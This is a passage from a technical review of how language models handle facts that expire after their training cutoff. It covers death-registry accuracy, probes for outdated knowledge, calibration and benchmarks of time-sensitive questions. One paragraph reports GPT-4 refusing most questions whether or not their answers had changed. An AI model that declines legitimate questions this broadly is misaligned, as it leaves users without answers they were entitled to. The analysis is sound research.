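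Coverage also explains the result for Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Its records contained 83.2% of all the deaths but 99.2% of the deaths among people enrolled in Medicare. So before a model treats a missing death record as evidence that someone is alive, it should check whether the source would normally include someone like them.

Combining the sources found 18 more deaths than the Social Security file alone, but also produced two more false ones. Agreement between two databases can be weaker evidence than it looks, because both may rely on the same report. Medicare takes most of its dates of death from the Social Security file, so an error there can appear in both.

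The National Death Index misses a small share of deaths, so some of the three people in the Social Security file who seemed to be alive may have died. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval for the file's positive predictive value runs from 96.8% to 99.8%, which is barely compatible with an error rate as low as the 0.22% in the 2026 audit.

### Why the death rate matters

A positive predictive value of 98.9% applies only to groups that die at a similar rate to these veterans. Two in five were at least 65 when the study began, and almost one in ten died within four years. In a younger group, there are fewer true deaths to find but just as many living people who could be wrongly recorded as dead.

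Let *d* be the share of people who have died, *s* the source's sensitivity, and *f* the share of living people with a false death record. Then

positive predictive value = *sd* / (*sd* + *f*(1 − *d*))

For the Social Security file in this study, *s* is 0.921 and *f* is 3/2,706, or about 1 in 900. In a population of 100,000 with a death rate of 0.5%, the file would contain 461 of the 500 deaths and list about 110 of the 99,500 living people as dead. Of 571 recorded deaths, 461 would be true, so the positive predictive value would be 81%. Almost one in five of the file's death records would now be false, even though its error rates are the same as before.

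That calculation depends heavily on *f*, which comes from just three people. The 2025 audit figures suggest a much lower value, about 1 in 30,000 per year, though this includes only errors the agency has found. The table gives the positive predictive value for both estimates, with sensitivity fixed at 92.1%.

| Share of people who have died | If 1 in 900 living people has a false record | If 1 in 30,000 does |
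|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 81% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 45% | 97% |

Both columns fall as deaths become rarer, but only the first falls far enough to change what a model should do. The right value of *f* for the current file is probably closer to 1 in 30,000, since a false death record usually causes trouble that people report. For less careful sources, such as websites that copy names from one another, *f* could be much higher than either value.

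The death rate used to judge a death record should fit the particular person, so a record for a man of 70 deserves more trust than one for a woman of 40. An employee who mistypes a Social Security number is as likely to enter a young person's number as an old person's, which is another reason to check a report of a young person's death carefully.

### Errors that differ by race

Errors in matching people to death records affect some groups more than others. Giesinger, Li and colleagues (2021) studied people exposed to the 2001 World Trade Center attack in *Confirming mortality in a longitudinal exposure cohort*. They sent 51,158 names to the National Death Index to look for deaths in 2015 and 2016, and got possible matches for 9,449. They compared the index's recommended cut-off scores with a more careful procedure that used two other algorithms and had people check uncertain cases against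 obituaries and contact records.

The careful procedure confirmed 749 deaths. The recommended cut-offs caught 621 of these, or 82.9%, and also declared 15 living people dead.

| Group | Confirmed deaths | Found by the cut-offs | Sensitivity | False deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 469 | 404 | 86.1% | 2 |
| Black | 113 | 88 | 77.9% | 2 |
| Latino | 87 | 68 | 78.2% | 2 |
| Asian | 39 | 29 | 74.4% | 7 |

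Of the 36 Asian participants the cut-offs classified as dead, 7 (19%) were alive, compared with 2 of the 406 white participants classified as dead. The Asian group is small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Missing Social Security numbers explain little of the gap. The researchers lacked a number for 37% of white participants and 44% of the others, but sensitivity was only six percentage points lower for people without one, so this would account for less than one point of the gap. Names are a more likely cause, because officials may write a Chinese name in either order or spell it several ways in English, and many people share the most common surnames.

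A model that relies on totals could miss this problem. The cut-offs classified 36 Asian participants as dead when 39 had died (92%), and 406 white participants as dead when 469 had died (87%). The Asian total looks more accurate because false deaths partly offset missed ones, even though the individual results were worse.

### Voter rolls

Election officials face a similar problem when they try to remove people who have moved away or registered twice. Kansas ran a programme called Crosscheck, which compared voter rolls from many states and flagged registrations with the same first name, surname and date of birth. In large files, coincidental matches on all three are common. Suppose 2,000 voters share a name and their birthdays are spread evenly over 60 years. They form almost two million pairs, about 90 of which would share a date of birth. The real number would be higher, because people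 with the same name tend to be of similar age.

In *One Person, One Vote* (2020), Goel, Meredith and colleagues estimated how many pairs of voting records from the 2012 presidential election would match by chance. They concluded that about one voter in 4,000 had voted twice, though the true rate could be lower because of small errors in the records of who had voted. They also found that a proposal to delete the older of two matching registrations could have obstructed about 300 legitimate votes for every double vote it prevented.

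Double voting is so rare that even a fairly precise match is poor evidence of it. Some matching registrations belong to two different people. Others belong to one person who moved to another state and registered there without cancelling the old registration, but who may still have voted only once.

*The Racial Burden of Voter List Maintenance Errors* (Huber, Meredith and colleagues, 2021) examined Wisconsin voters flagged as having moved because other government records suggested a new address. Officials sent these voters postcards and listed those who didn't reply in a special poll book. At least 4% of the people listed later voted at their registered address, which suggests that they had never moved. Among those listed, voters from racial minorities were twice as likely as white voters to do so.

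The researchers could detect a mistake only when the person voted, so 4% is a minimum. If half of the people who hadn't moved didn't vote, the real error rate would be 8%. The postcards were meant to catch these mistakes, but people ignore mail for many reasons, so the lack of a reply was weak evidence that someone had moved.

### What it means to find a record, or not to find one

Likelihood ratios can show separately how strongly finding a death record suggests that someone has died and how strongly finding none suggests that they are alive. In the veterans study, a person who had died was about 830 times as likely to appear in the Social Security death file as a living person. If a 70-year-old man had a 2.9% chance of having died, a matching record would raise that chance to 96%.

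Finding no record in that file would divide the odds of death by about 13 and lower the probability from 2.9% to 0.2%. Finding none in the veterans' hospital records would lower it only to 2.6%. Most web searches for private individuals are probably more like the hospital records than that file, because many families never publish a death notice online. A model that searches for an obscure person and finds nothing should therefore keep roughly its original estimate of the probability that the person has died.

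Recent deaths need extra care because registries take time to record them. At the time of Sohn and colleagues' study, the National Death Index added each year's deaths about 12 months after the year ended, so a death could take up to two years to appear. If a model searched a source like that 15 months after its training cutoff and found no record of a person's death, that would be almost no evidence about whether the person had died since the cutoff.

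## Whether a model's confidence falls when its facts expire

Life tables and death registries are evidence from outside the model. A model's own confidence would be easier to obtain, because it comes with every answer. If a model's confidence in an official's name fell once that official had left office, a program could look up the low-confidence answers and accept the rest.

An election doesn't change a model's weights, so the model's confidence still reflects its training text and can't respond to the result. Tom Wolf was governor of Pennsylvania until January 2023. If a model's training text ends in September 2022, it may pair his name with that title thousands of times. When someone asks in 2024 who the governor is, the model gives "Wolf" a high probability because that answer was common in its training text, as "Paris" was for the capital of France.

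The usual measures of confidence share this weakness. Token entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, so it is low here, where almost all the probability is on one name. To measure semantic entropy, a program asks the same question several times and checks whether the answers agree in meaning. A model that has learned only one name will repeat it, so its stale answer looks reliable.

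### Ranking and calibration

Researchers often compare such signals by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen fact that has changed gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fact that hasn't, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a detector gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two changed facts, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 to three unchanged ones. Matching each changed fact with each unchanged one makes six pairs. The changed fact has the higher score in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

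Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A signal can therefore rank answers well and be badly calibrated, or the reverse. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives 70% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones is 0.5. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this case.

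Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found the opposite combination in ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, which estimated its chance of resolving each of 100 open conjectures in geometry. The estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved only about 10% of the conjectures. Its AUROC was 0.714, so its estimates tended to be higher for the conjectures it resolved. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the score of about 0.09 it would have received for estimating 10% for every conjecture.

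### Detecting changed facts from a model's internal states

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model contains a better signal of outdated knowledge than its confidence. They took the dated histories of 1,342 facts from Wikidata, a public database, covering who leads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company. They wrote 3,511 questions about these facts, each naming a year between 2010 and 2026, and put them to six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

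They counted a fact as changed if its holder at the model's cutoff differed from its holder in April 2026. Then they labelled each answer by comparing it with the fact's history. The last column gives the counts for Llama 2, the oldest of the six models.

| Label | Changed since the cutoff? | Whom the model named | Llama 2 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | no | the right holder | 279 |
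| Anachronism | no | someone who left before the cutoff | 130 |
| Stale recall | yes | someone who left before the cutoff | 190 |
| Obsolete-current | yes | the holder at the cutoff | 165 |
| Confabulation | yes | nobody in the recorded history | 864 |

"Wolf" for the governor of Pennsylvania in 2024 is an obsolete-current answer. "Tuchel" for the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026 is a stale recall, because Thomas Tuchel left the club in 2020, almost two years before Llama 2's cutoff. Confabulations, or invented answers, outnumber both kinds together, though some may be real names that the matching software failed to recognise.

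As a model answers, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. For each model, Elbadry and colleagues trained a probe on the hidden state near the start of the answer to give changed facts a high score. They used 80% of the facts for training and the rest for testing, so the probe could not succeed by memorising particular offices.

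Most questions about changed facts concerned recent years, so a probe could score well using the year alone. With all years included, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98. When the researchers kept only years after each model's cutoff year, the range fell to 0.80 to 0.93, which is the fairer result.

| Model | Assumed cutoff | Probe | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe (SAPLMA) |
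|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | September 2022 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | June 2024 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B | June 2024 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

Averaged over the six models, the methods based on correctness, uncertainty and consistency scored between 0.49 and 0.56, barely better than guessing. The test is harsh on these methods because they are meant to detect wrong answers, but it scores them on detecting changed facts. These small models are often wrong about facts that haven't changed. Depending on the model, 46% to 76% of answers fall into a category that appears to hold such errors. Correctly flagging those answers as wrong would not improve a method's score.

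Confidence seems to fall a little for stale recalls. About 31% of them had lower entropy than the median correct answer, compared with the 50% expected if entropy were distributed the same way in both groups. However, in many of these cases the training text had covered the successor, so the model had a second name to choose from. For obsolete-current answers there would usually be no second name, so confidence probably falls less, but Elbadry and colleagues don't report entropy for that group separately.

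### A simple hazard rate and a limited budget for checking

The strongest alternative to the probe used only how often each fact had changed, and nothing from inside the model. For each fact, the researchers divided the number of changes before the cutoff by the years of recorded history to get a yearly rate, λ, and put it into the constant-hazard formula, 1 − exp(−λ*t*). On the 92% of questions whose facts had changed at least once before the cutoff, this gave an AUROC of 0.709, compared with 0.905 for the probe. On the other 8%, every fact has a rate of zero, so the formula can't rank them, while the probe scored 0.777.

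This hazard estimate is very crude because it leaves out election dates, term limits, and the holder's age and time in office. A better estimate would probably narrow the gap.

AUROC covers every threshold, but a developer usually has a fixed budget for searches. The researchers therefore simulated a system that could check only 20% of a model's answers and measured what share of the stale answers each method would catch.

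| Method for choosing what to check | All questions | Facts with an earlier change | Facts with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| First-token entropy | 45% | 45% | 44% |
| Hazard rate | 49% | 52% | 20% |
| Probe | 63% | 64% | 48% |

Semantic entropy caught 24%, and a correctness probe built the same way as the main probe caught 29%. The main probe clearly helps, but a developer without access to a model's hidden states could get much of the benefit from turnover rates. First-token entropy also did far better here than expected from its AUROC for changed facts.

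Every check in the simulation returned the correct answer, so a real search engine would fix fewer errors. The researchers report that the probe raised overall accuracy to 76.5%, compared with 73.0% for entropy. Their figures imply that the models were right about 65% of the time without any checking. This is hard to reconcile with the counts of labelled answers, in which every model was right on less than a quarter of the questions. The accuracy figures therefore deserve less weight than the shares caught.

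### How a model could anticipate changes after its cutoff

A probe can't extract information that a model never had, so an AUROC of 0.93 for changes after the cutoff needs explaining. The assumed cutoffs might be too early, in which case the training data could have included some of the changes. Fine-tuning might have added later facts. Or the hidden states might reflect how likely each fact was to change, based on information about it in the training text.

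To test whether misdated cutoffs affected their results, Elbadry and colleagues treated each cutoff as uncertain by up to a year either way and dropped every training fact whose label depended on the exact date. On an expanded dataset with 18 kinds of fact, the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.882 to 0.840, which shows that developers can train a probe without an exact cutoff. But they kept the same test facts and labels, so the models may already have learned about some of the changes in the test.

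Release dates are better evidence. Mistral released the tested model on September 27, 2023, the month of its assumed cutoff, so neither pretraining nor fine-tuning can have included later text. Its probe still had the highest score of the six. Gemma 2 9B also came out in the month of its assumed cutoff and scored 0.80. Pęzik and colleagues measured a cutoff of October 2023 for Llama 3.1, two months before the assumed one, and an error in that direction would not have given the model extra knowledge.

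Later training data may still have raised Llama 2's score. According to Meta's documentation, the model's pretraining text ends in September 2022, but some of its fine-tuning data runs to July 2023, after Josh Shapiro replaced Wolf. However, Mistral's result shows that a high score doesn't require such data.

To support their claim that the signal belongs to the particular model, the researchers compared pairs of models with different cutoffs. They asked both models the same questions about facts that changed between the two cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff had the higher score in 97.5% to 99.8% of cases.

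Those percentages are less impressive than they look, because each model had its own probe, trained on different labels. The earlier model's labels counted these changes as coming after the cutoff, and the later model's did not. The probes may also have been trained on many of the facts they were tested on, since the comparison of Llama 2 with Qwen 2.5 used 985 questions and a held-out fifth of the dataset would be only about 700. The researchers say that in other tests they scored each fact with a probe that had not been trained on it, but they don't say this for the comparison. A cleaner control would train a probe on one model's hidden states with the other model's labels.

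The signal most likely comes mainly from expected turnover. The hazard formula shows that past turnover alone predicts a good deal, and training text contains many other clues, such as a coach's losing streak, a chairman's planned retirement or the date of an election. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) found that six language models' confidence and internal representations differed between facts that can change and facts that can't.

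Two of Elbadry and colleagues' results fit this explanation. A probe trained on 17 kinds of fact still reached an AUROC of 0.821 on the remaining kind, so it had learned something more general than how often particular kinds of fact change, such as how often football clubs replace their coaches. It did best on facts whose holders often appeared near dates in Dolma, a public collection of web text. Its AUROC was 0.945 for the top quarter of these facts and 0.782 for the bottom quarter. A model can form better expectations about an office if it has read more about it. Dolma isn't the training text of any of the six models, so the link is indirect.

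The probe was also tested on facts that changed during the same years as its training facts, so it could learn which kinds of office had unusually high turnover in that period. A developer would want to train a probe on past changes and use it on the next year's changes. The researchers leave that test for future work.

They checked whether the signal was just ordinary doubt. The probe's direction in the hidden states was almost perpendicular to those of the correctness and uncertainty probes, with cosines of at most 0.09. This is weak evidence that the signal is distinct, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Removing both of the other directions changed the probe's AUROC by at most 0.002, which is stronger evidence.

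It is less clear whether a model uses this information when it answers. The researchers found another direction that affects which of several office-holders the model favours. Removing it changed none of Llama 2's answers and at most 9% of any other tested model's. They conclude that the models represent the competition between names but don't use it to answer. But this direction was almost unrelated to the probe's, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models use the signal the probe reads.

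### Lowering confidence as a fact ages

A system can also adjust a model's confidence from outside. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, introduced the task of predicting how long a fact will stay true, and lowered a system's confidence when the elapsed time exceeded that duration. Their better version predicts a probability for each of 13 possible durations. If *c* is the original confidence, *d* the fact's duration and *m* the elapsed time, then

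adjusted confidence = *c* × P(*d* ≥ *m*)

A predictor of how long facts stay true was trained on Wikidata facts and tested on questions that people had typed into a search engine. Over 60% of its predictions were within three years of the true duration.

They then applied the rule to two question-answering systems trained on answers from 2018. T5 answered from memory, and DPR searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The test had 322 questions with answers correct as of 2021, and 157 of those answers had changed since 2018. T5's accuracy fell from 36.0% on the 2018 answers to 17.4% on the 2021 ones.

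The table shows the effect on calibration error in 2021. To calculate the error, the researchers sorted answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Adjustment | T5 error | T5 AUROC | DPR error | DPR AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.265 | 0.766 | 0.433 | 0.629 |
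| Same reduction for every answer | 0.180 | 0.757 | 0.259 | 0.627 |
| Predicted duration | 0.131 | 0.765 | 0.235 | 0.654 |
| Confidence set to zero for every changed fact | 0.116 | 0.749 | 0.172 | 0.708 |

The duration rule cut calibration error by 51% for T5 and 46% for DPR, but most of that came from lowering confidence overall. Reducing confidence by the same amount for every answer achieved 63% of the improvement for T5 and 88% for DPR. The rule barely changed the AUROC, so although the systems' overall confidence became more appropriate, it was little better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

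The rule also has a flaw, which Zhang and Choi acknowledge. It compares the time since the cutoff with a fact's whole duration, although the fact had usually been true for some time before the cutoff. Suppose an office has fixed four-year terms and a model's information is three years old. The rule doesn't lower the model's confidence, because three years is less than four. But if the cutoff fell at a random point in the term, there is a 75% chance that the term has since ended.

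If the hazard rate is constant, it doesn't matter when the holder took office, so the model can multiply its credence at the cutoff by the probability that the holder has stayed since then. For an office with an average tenure of four years, that probability is 73% after 15 months. A model that was 90% sure who held the office at the cutoff should then be about 66% sure.

Zhang and Choi also gave the questions to GPT-4, which tended to refuse when an answer might be out of date. It declined 95% of the questions whose answers had changed and 79% of those whose answers hadn't. Its refusals predicted which answers had changed with an AUROC of only 0.58. GPT-4 was evidently cautious about dates in general, and its caution depended little on whether a particular fact had changed.

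### Whether models can state good probabilities

Multiplying a model's confidence by the survival function only works if that confidence is reasonable to begin with, and small models are bad at stating theirs. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites work in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that small models' stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points on a hard exam with ten options per question. Five of Elbadry and colleagues' six models are about this size, so asking them how sure they were would probably not have exposed their stale answers.

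Larger models can do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them give a probability with each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 they would have scored by guessing at random among the four options and stating 25% confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of the newer models tested.

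A model could only guess the answers to a quarter of the questions, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on April 1, 2026. The better models usually gave 25% confidence on these, so they can recognise when they are guessing. This is harder with a question about the governor of Pennsylvania, because the model has learned a name and nothing in the question suggests that the name may be out of date.

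A model may also have a better estimate of its accuracy than the one it states, just as the probe for changed facts found useful information that did not reach the answer. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found well-calibrated information about accuracy in models' hidden states, in a direction almost perpendicular to the one that determined their stated confidence. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal estimate improved calibration four- to sevenfold.

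### Forecasting and the present tense

For a model without search, "Who is the prime minister of Britain?" is a forecasting question. The model has learned from its training data who held the office at its cutoff, and must predict whether that person still does. AI systems have recently become very good at forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 93% of the time. The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

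This near-tie applies to the best bots working as a team. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points. The strongest systems are usually specialised, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind. He warns that nobody yet knows how well forecasting skill carries over to unusual kinds of question.

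Many of the bots can search for recent news. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* describes eleven bots that used the same model with different search tools and performed about equally well. A model answering from memory has no recent news, so it should forecast less accurately. It can still use the turnover rates, election dates and ages in its training text.

There is little sign that models become less confident in expired facts when a question is in the present tense, though they do respond to dates in a question. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) tested 18 models and found that the probability they gave a fact was highest for dates when it was true and fell gradually for dates further away. The best five models told correct dated statements from incorrect ones 72% to 83% of the time. But a present-tense question contains no date, and when *Do Language Models Consistently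 Encode the Current Year?* asked models for the latest holder or host, no model's answers consistently pointed to one year.

No published study seems to have tested current models on this directly, though the test would be easy to run. A researcher could take a model with a cutoff of September 2025, turn off search, and give it both its cutoff and today's date, December 5, 2026. In one conversation, the researcher would ask who the British prime minister is and how sure the model is. In another, the researcher would ask for the probability that Keir Starmer, who held the office at the cutoff, would still hold it on December 5, 2026. At the turnover rate of the past decade, the second answer should be about 54%. If the model names Starmer with 95% confidence in the first conversation and gives 54% in the second, it can account for turnover when asked for a forecast but doesn't do so when asked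 in the present tense. Repeating this for several hundred offices and comparing the Brier scores would show how much the present-tense wording reduces accuracy.

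## What tests of time-sensitive questions measure

Researchers have published tests of time-sensitive questions since about 2021. Nearly all score whether a model names the right person, place or number, and few measure its confidence. Most follow one of three designs.

| Design | Sample question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The question names a date | Which president of Brazil left office four months before May 1, 2019? | Michel Temer |
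| The question is about the present, and the testers refresh the answer | Who is the president of the United States? | Whoever holds the office that day |
| The test pairs changed and unchanged facts | Which Vietnamese provinces contain the communes of Hòa Hiệp and Mù Cả? | Ho Chi Minh City, which absorbed Hòa Hiệp's old province in 2025, and Lai Châu, as before |

### Dated questions and refreshed answers

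TimeQA (2021) turned facts from Wikidata into questions that each state a time, so naming the best-known holder of an office was not enough. In TempLAMA (2022), models fill a gap in a sentence about the same fact in successive years. StreamingQA (2022) covered 14 years of news, which let researchers update a model with later articles and test it again. RealTimeQA (2023) published new questions about the news every week. FreshQA (2024) has 600 handwritten questions, some with false premises, and its answers are updated as the world changes. In RecencyQA, models must say how often an answer changes instead of giving the answer.

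If a question specifies a date, its answer doesn't change, so testers can reuse it. But a model can answer it correctly without any idea what year it is.

*Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TDBench, a newer test that generates time-sensitive questions automatically. It starts from tables in which every row has a start date and an end date, such as a list of each country's leaders. A program picks one of 13 possible relations between two periods, such as one ending exactly when the other begins, and writes a database query for it. GPT-4o turns the query into an English question, and the database supplies the answer. The question about Brazil's president comes from this process.

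Kim and colleagues also check the dates in a model's explanation. A model may correctly name the king of Sweden but give the wrong date for the start of his reign. On questions about the present, the average score of eight models fell by 21.7 percentage points when these dates also had to be right. The model that graded the dates made mistakes about 9% of the time, so the true drop may be somewhat different. Wrong dates matter for estimating turnover, because a model with the wrong starting year for a fixed term will also be wrong about when it ends.

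### Old answers that crowd out current ones

A model can give a stale answer even if its training text contained the new one, because older documents may outnumber newer ones. In *When Facts Change*, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a test called evolveQA to measure this. They collected announcements from Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and the World Health Organization's reports on disease outbreaks, then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to find details that changed over time and write questions about them. For example, the answer to one question, how many of Amazon's regions support its search service Kendra, changed from four to five and then to seven.

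For each model, evolveQA excludes documents from after the model's cutoff and counts the latest remaining answer as correct. This is fair to models of different ages, but it limits the test to changes that a model could have read about, so the test can't show whether a model allows for changes after its cutoff.

The largest version has 922 questions, and a control set has about 1,200 on details that didn't change. When the researchers checked a sample of 100 questions, 80 passed all their quality criteria. Twelve models answered each question freely and also chose from a list of options. Claude Sonnet 4 sorted the free answers into current, outdated and otherwise wrong. These are some of the results for Amazon's announcements:

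| Model | Free answer current | Free answer outdated | Right option chosen | Unchanged facts, free answer | Unchanged facts, right option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 30% | 43% | 60% | 55% | 82% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (v2) | 27% | 50% | 63% | 46% | 82% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 48% | 66% | 36% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12% | 37% | 53% | 19% | 58% |

When a model had written an outdated answer, it chose the current one from the options in 32% to 45% of cases, depending on the source. Nakshatri and colleagues conclude that models often hold the current fact but fail to recall it. That is probably true in some cases, but these percentages are weaker evidence than they look. If each question had four options, guessing would be right 25% of the time. Options also helped with facts that had never changed. Averaged over the 12 models, they raised accuracy by 35 to 47 points on changed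 facts and 22 to 38 points on unchanged ones. Within each source, the gain was only 5 to 13 points larger for changed facts.

Telling the models a "current date" changed their accuracy by less than five points in either direction. But the dates were from before each model's cutoff, so the experiment doesn't show how telling a model today's date would affect its accuracy.

### Vietnam's reform as a test

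On July 1, 2025, Vietnam reduced its provinces from 63 to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 local units with 3,321. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) uses this reform to build 7,995 questions. An official table lists the successors of every old local unit (a "ward" in the paper), so the right answers are objective. Eleven provinces and some wards stayed the same and serve as controls. The questions cover all four combinations of changed or unchanged province and ward.

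Researchers tested 67 models on a 2025 reorganization that eliminated some provinces. To find out which models had learned about it, they asked for the current province of wards whose old province had disappeared, and began each question with a phrase meaning "after the 2025 reorganization". Twenty models answered at least half of these questions correctly. The researchers then asked the same questions without mentioning the reorganization. Fourteen of the 20 models gave the new province alone for at most 11% of the wards. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 52%, and Muse-Glimmer, whose prompt template automatically adds today's date, did so for 55%.

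Starting the question with "as of" and a recent month raised six models to 100%, though Claude Haiku 5.5 reached only 20%. A test that asks plain questions would therefore make most of these models look as if they had never learned of the reform, while a test that mentions the reform would overstate how well they answer ordinary users.

The wording of the questions could explain some of the old answers, because a question about a ward in an abolished district may seem to ask about the old map. Phan and Nguyen therefore also asked questions that used the wards' new names and left out the districts. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 then gave the new province first for 85% to 93% of names that had also existed before the reform. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave only the old province for 82% of them, so this explanation doesn't fit every model.

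The position of the date mattered too. The table shows how often models gave only the old province when the question named a ward and its district but no province.

| Where the date appears | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, as today's date | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models | 70–78% for GPT-6 and Kimi K3, less for the others |
| Start of the question, as "as of" | 10–86% for seven of eight models, 1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% for seven of eight models |

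Letting models look up the date helped little. Without reasoning, five of six models never used the date tool Phan and Nguyen offered. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, used it for 29% of questions and gave the old province every time. The researchers designed these experiments after seeing their main results, and each figure comes from a single run on 80 wards in 24 old provinces, so small differences mean little. The large differences suggest that a developer who puts today's date in the system prompt can't assume the model will apply it to each question.

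Knowing the date doesn't help models with every kind of fact. WikiRecentChanges (2026) pairs about 2,400 facts that changed in 2025 with 2,381 stable ones. Phan and Nguyen report that telling models the date and their training cutoff brought mostly small gains on that test.

### Expired answers and one-sided tests

The answer key to a question about the present can become outdated. Three Vietnamese provinces became centrally run cities in 2026, and 22 rural communes became urban wards. Four of the ViAdminShift questions now have answers that are correct only for July 2025. Phan and Nguyen put that date in the test's version number, but anyone who overlooks it when running the test will mark some up-to-date answers wrong.

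Newer models may also have learned the changes that a test treats as new. *EvoWiki* (2024) sorts facts by what happened after a model's cutoff. Stable facts stayed the same, evolved facts changed, and uncharted facts are new. Its original version assumes a cutoff of January 2024 and a test date of May 2024. If a model's training text runs to June 2026, all those changes happened before its cutoff, so its score would reflect what it learned in training. Testers can move the dates forward, but then they need new questions, and the new scores can't be compared with the old ones.

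A test that contains only changed facts has a different weakness, because a model could get full marks for recognising change by saying that everything has changed. In *Carpe Diem*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2023) addressed this early on with a test built from successive versions of Wikipedia. The test included unchanged facts as well as edited ones and counted outdated answers separately. They found that models struggled to drop old information even after further training on the new text, particularly when a number or a date had changed.

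ViAdminShift shows why a test should include facts that haven't changed. When a question mentioned a recent date or the reform, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 wrongly placed some wards from untouched provinces in a neighbouring province. Their accuracy on wards in untouched provinces fell by 18 to 21 points. MiniMax-M3, one of the models that had not learned about the reform, went from 0% to 43% on the changed wards when the question mentioned it, probably by guessing which neighbour had absorbed each province. A test with only changed wards would have missed the errors in untouched provinces and given MiniMax-M3 credit for guessing.

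### Asking a model to forget

Testers wouldn't have to wait for new events if a model could reason as though its training had ended earlier. They could tell the model that its cutoff was December 2020, ask whether a minister would still be in office in 2022, and score the answer immediately. However, the model may already know what happened.

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tested how well such instructions work on three models. They asked some questions directly about events after the pretended cutoff, and others about outcomes that depended on those events, without mentioning the events themselves. They compared a plain instruction with a prompt that also had the model state its pretended cutoff and recall relevant facts, with their years, before answering. The table shows how often the models answered as if they had no later knowledge.

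| Model | Direct questions, plain instruction | Direct questions, with recall | Indirect questions, plain instruction | Indirect questions, with recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 80% | 39% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 74% | 51% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 79% | 62% | 70% |

Telling GPT-4o to think step by step lowered its success rate on the indirect questions from 51% to 25%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later events. The same instruction barely changed GPT-OSS-120B's success rate.

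Asai and colleagues also asked Llama whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with pretended cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event. With the plain instruction, Llama answered correctly 67% of the time when the cutoff was the year of the event and 75% when it was nine years earlier. With the recall steps, it answered correctly between 89% and 91% of the time at every distance. But the right answer was always "no", so a model that denied every event, including those before the cutoff, would have scored 100%. The test needs events from before the cutoff as controls, just as a test of changed facts needs unchanged facts.

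Phan and Nguyen's results don't settle the matter either. When they told models that the date was January 1, 2025, every model gave only the old province for at least 80% of the changed wards. But 12 of the 16 models did so for at least 89% of those wards when given no date, so adding the date could have raised their rates only slightly.

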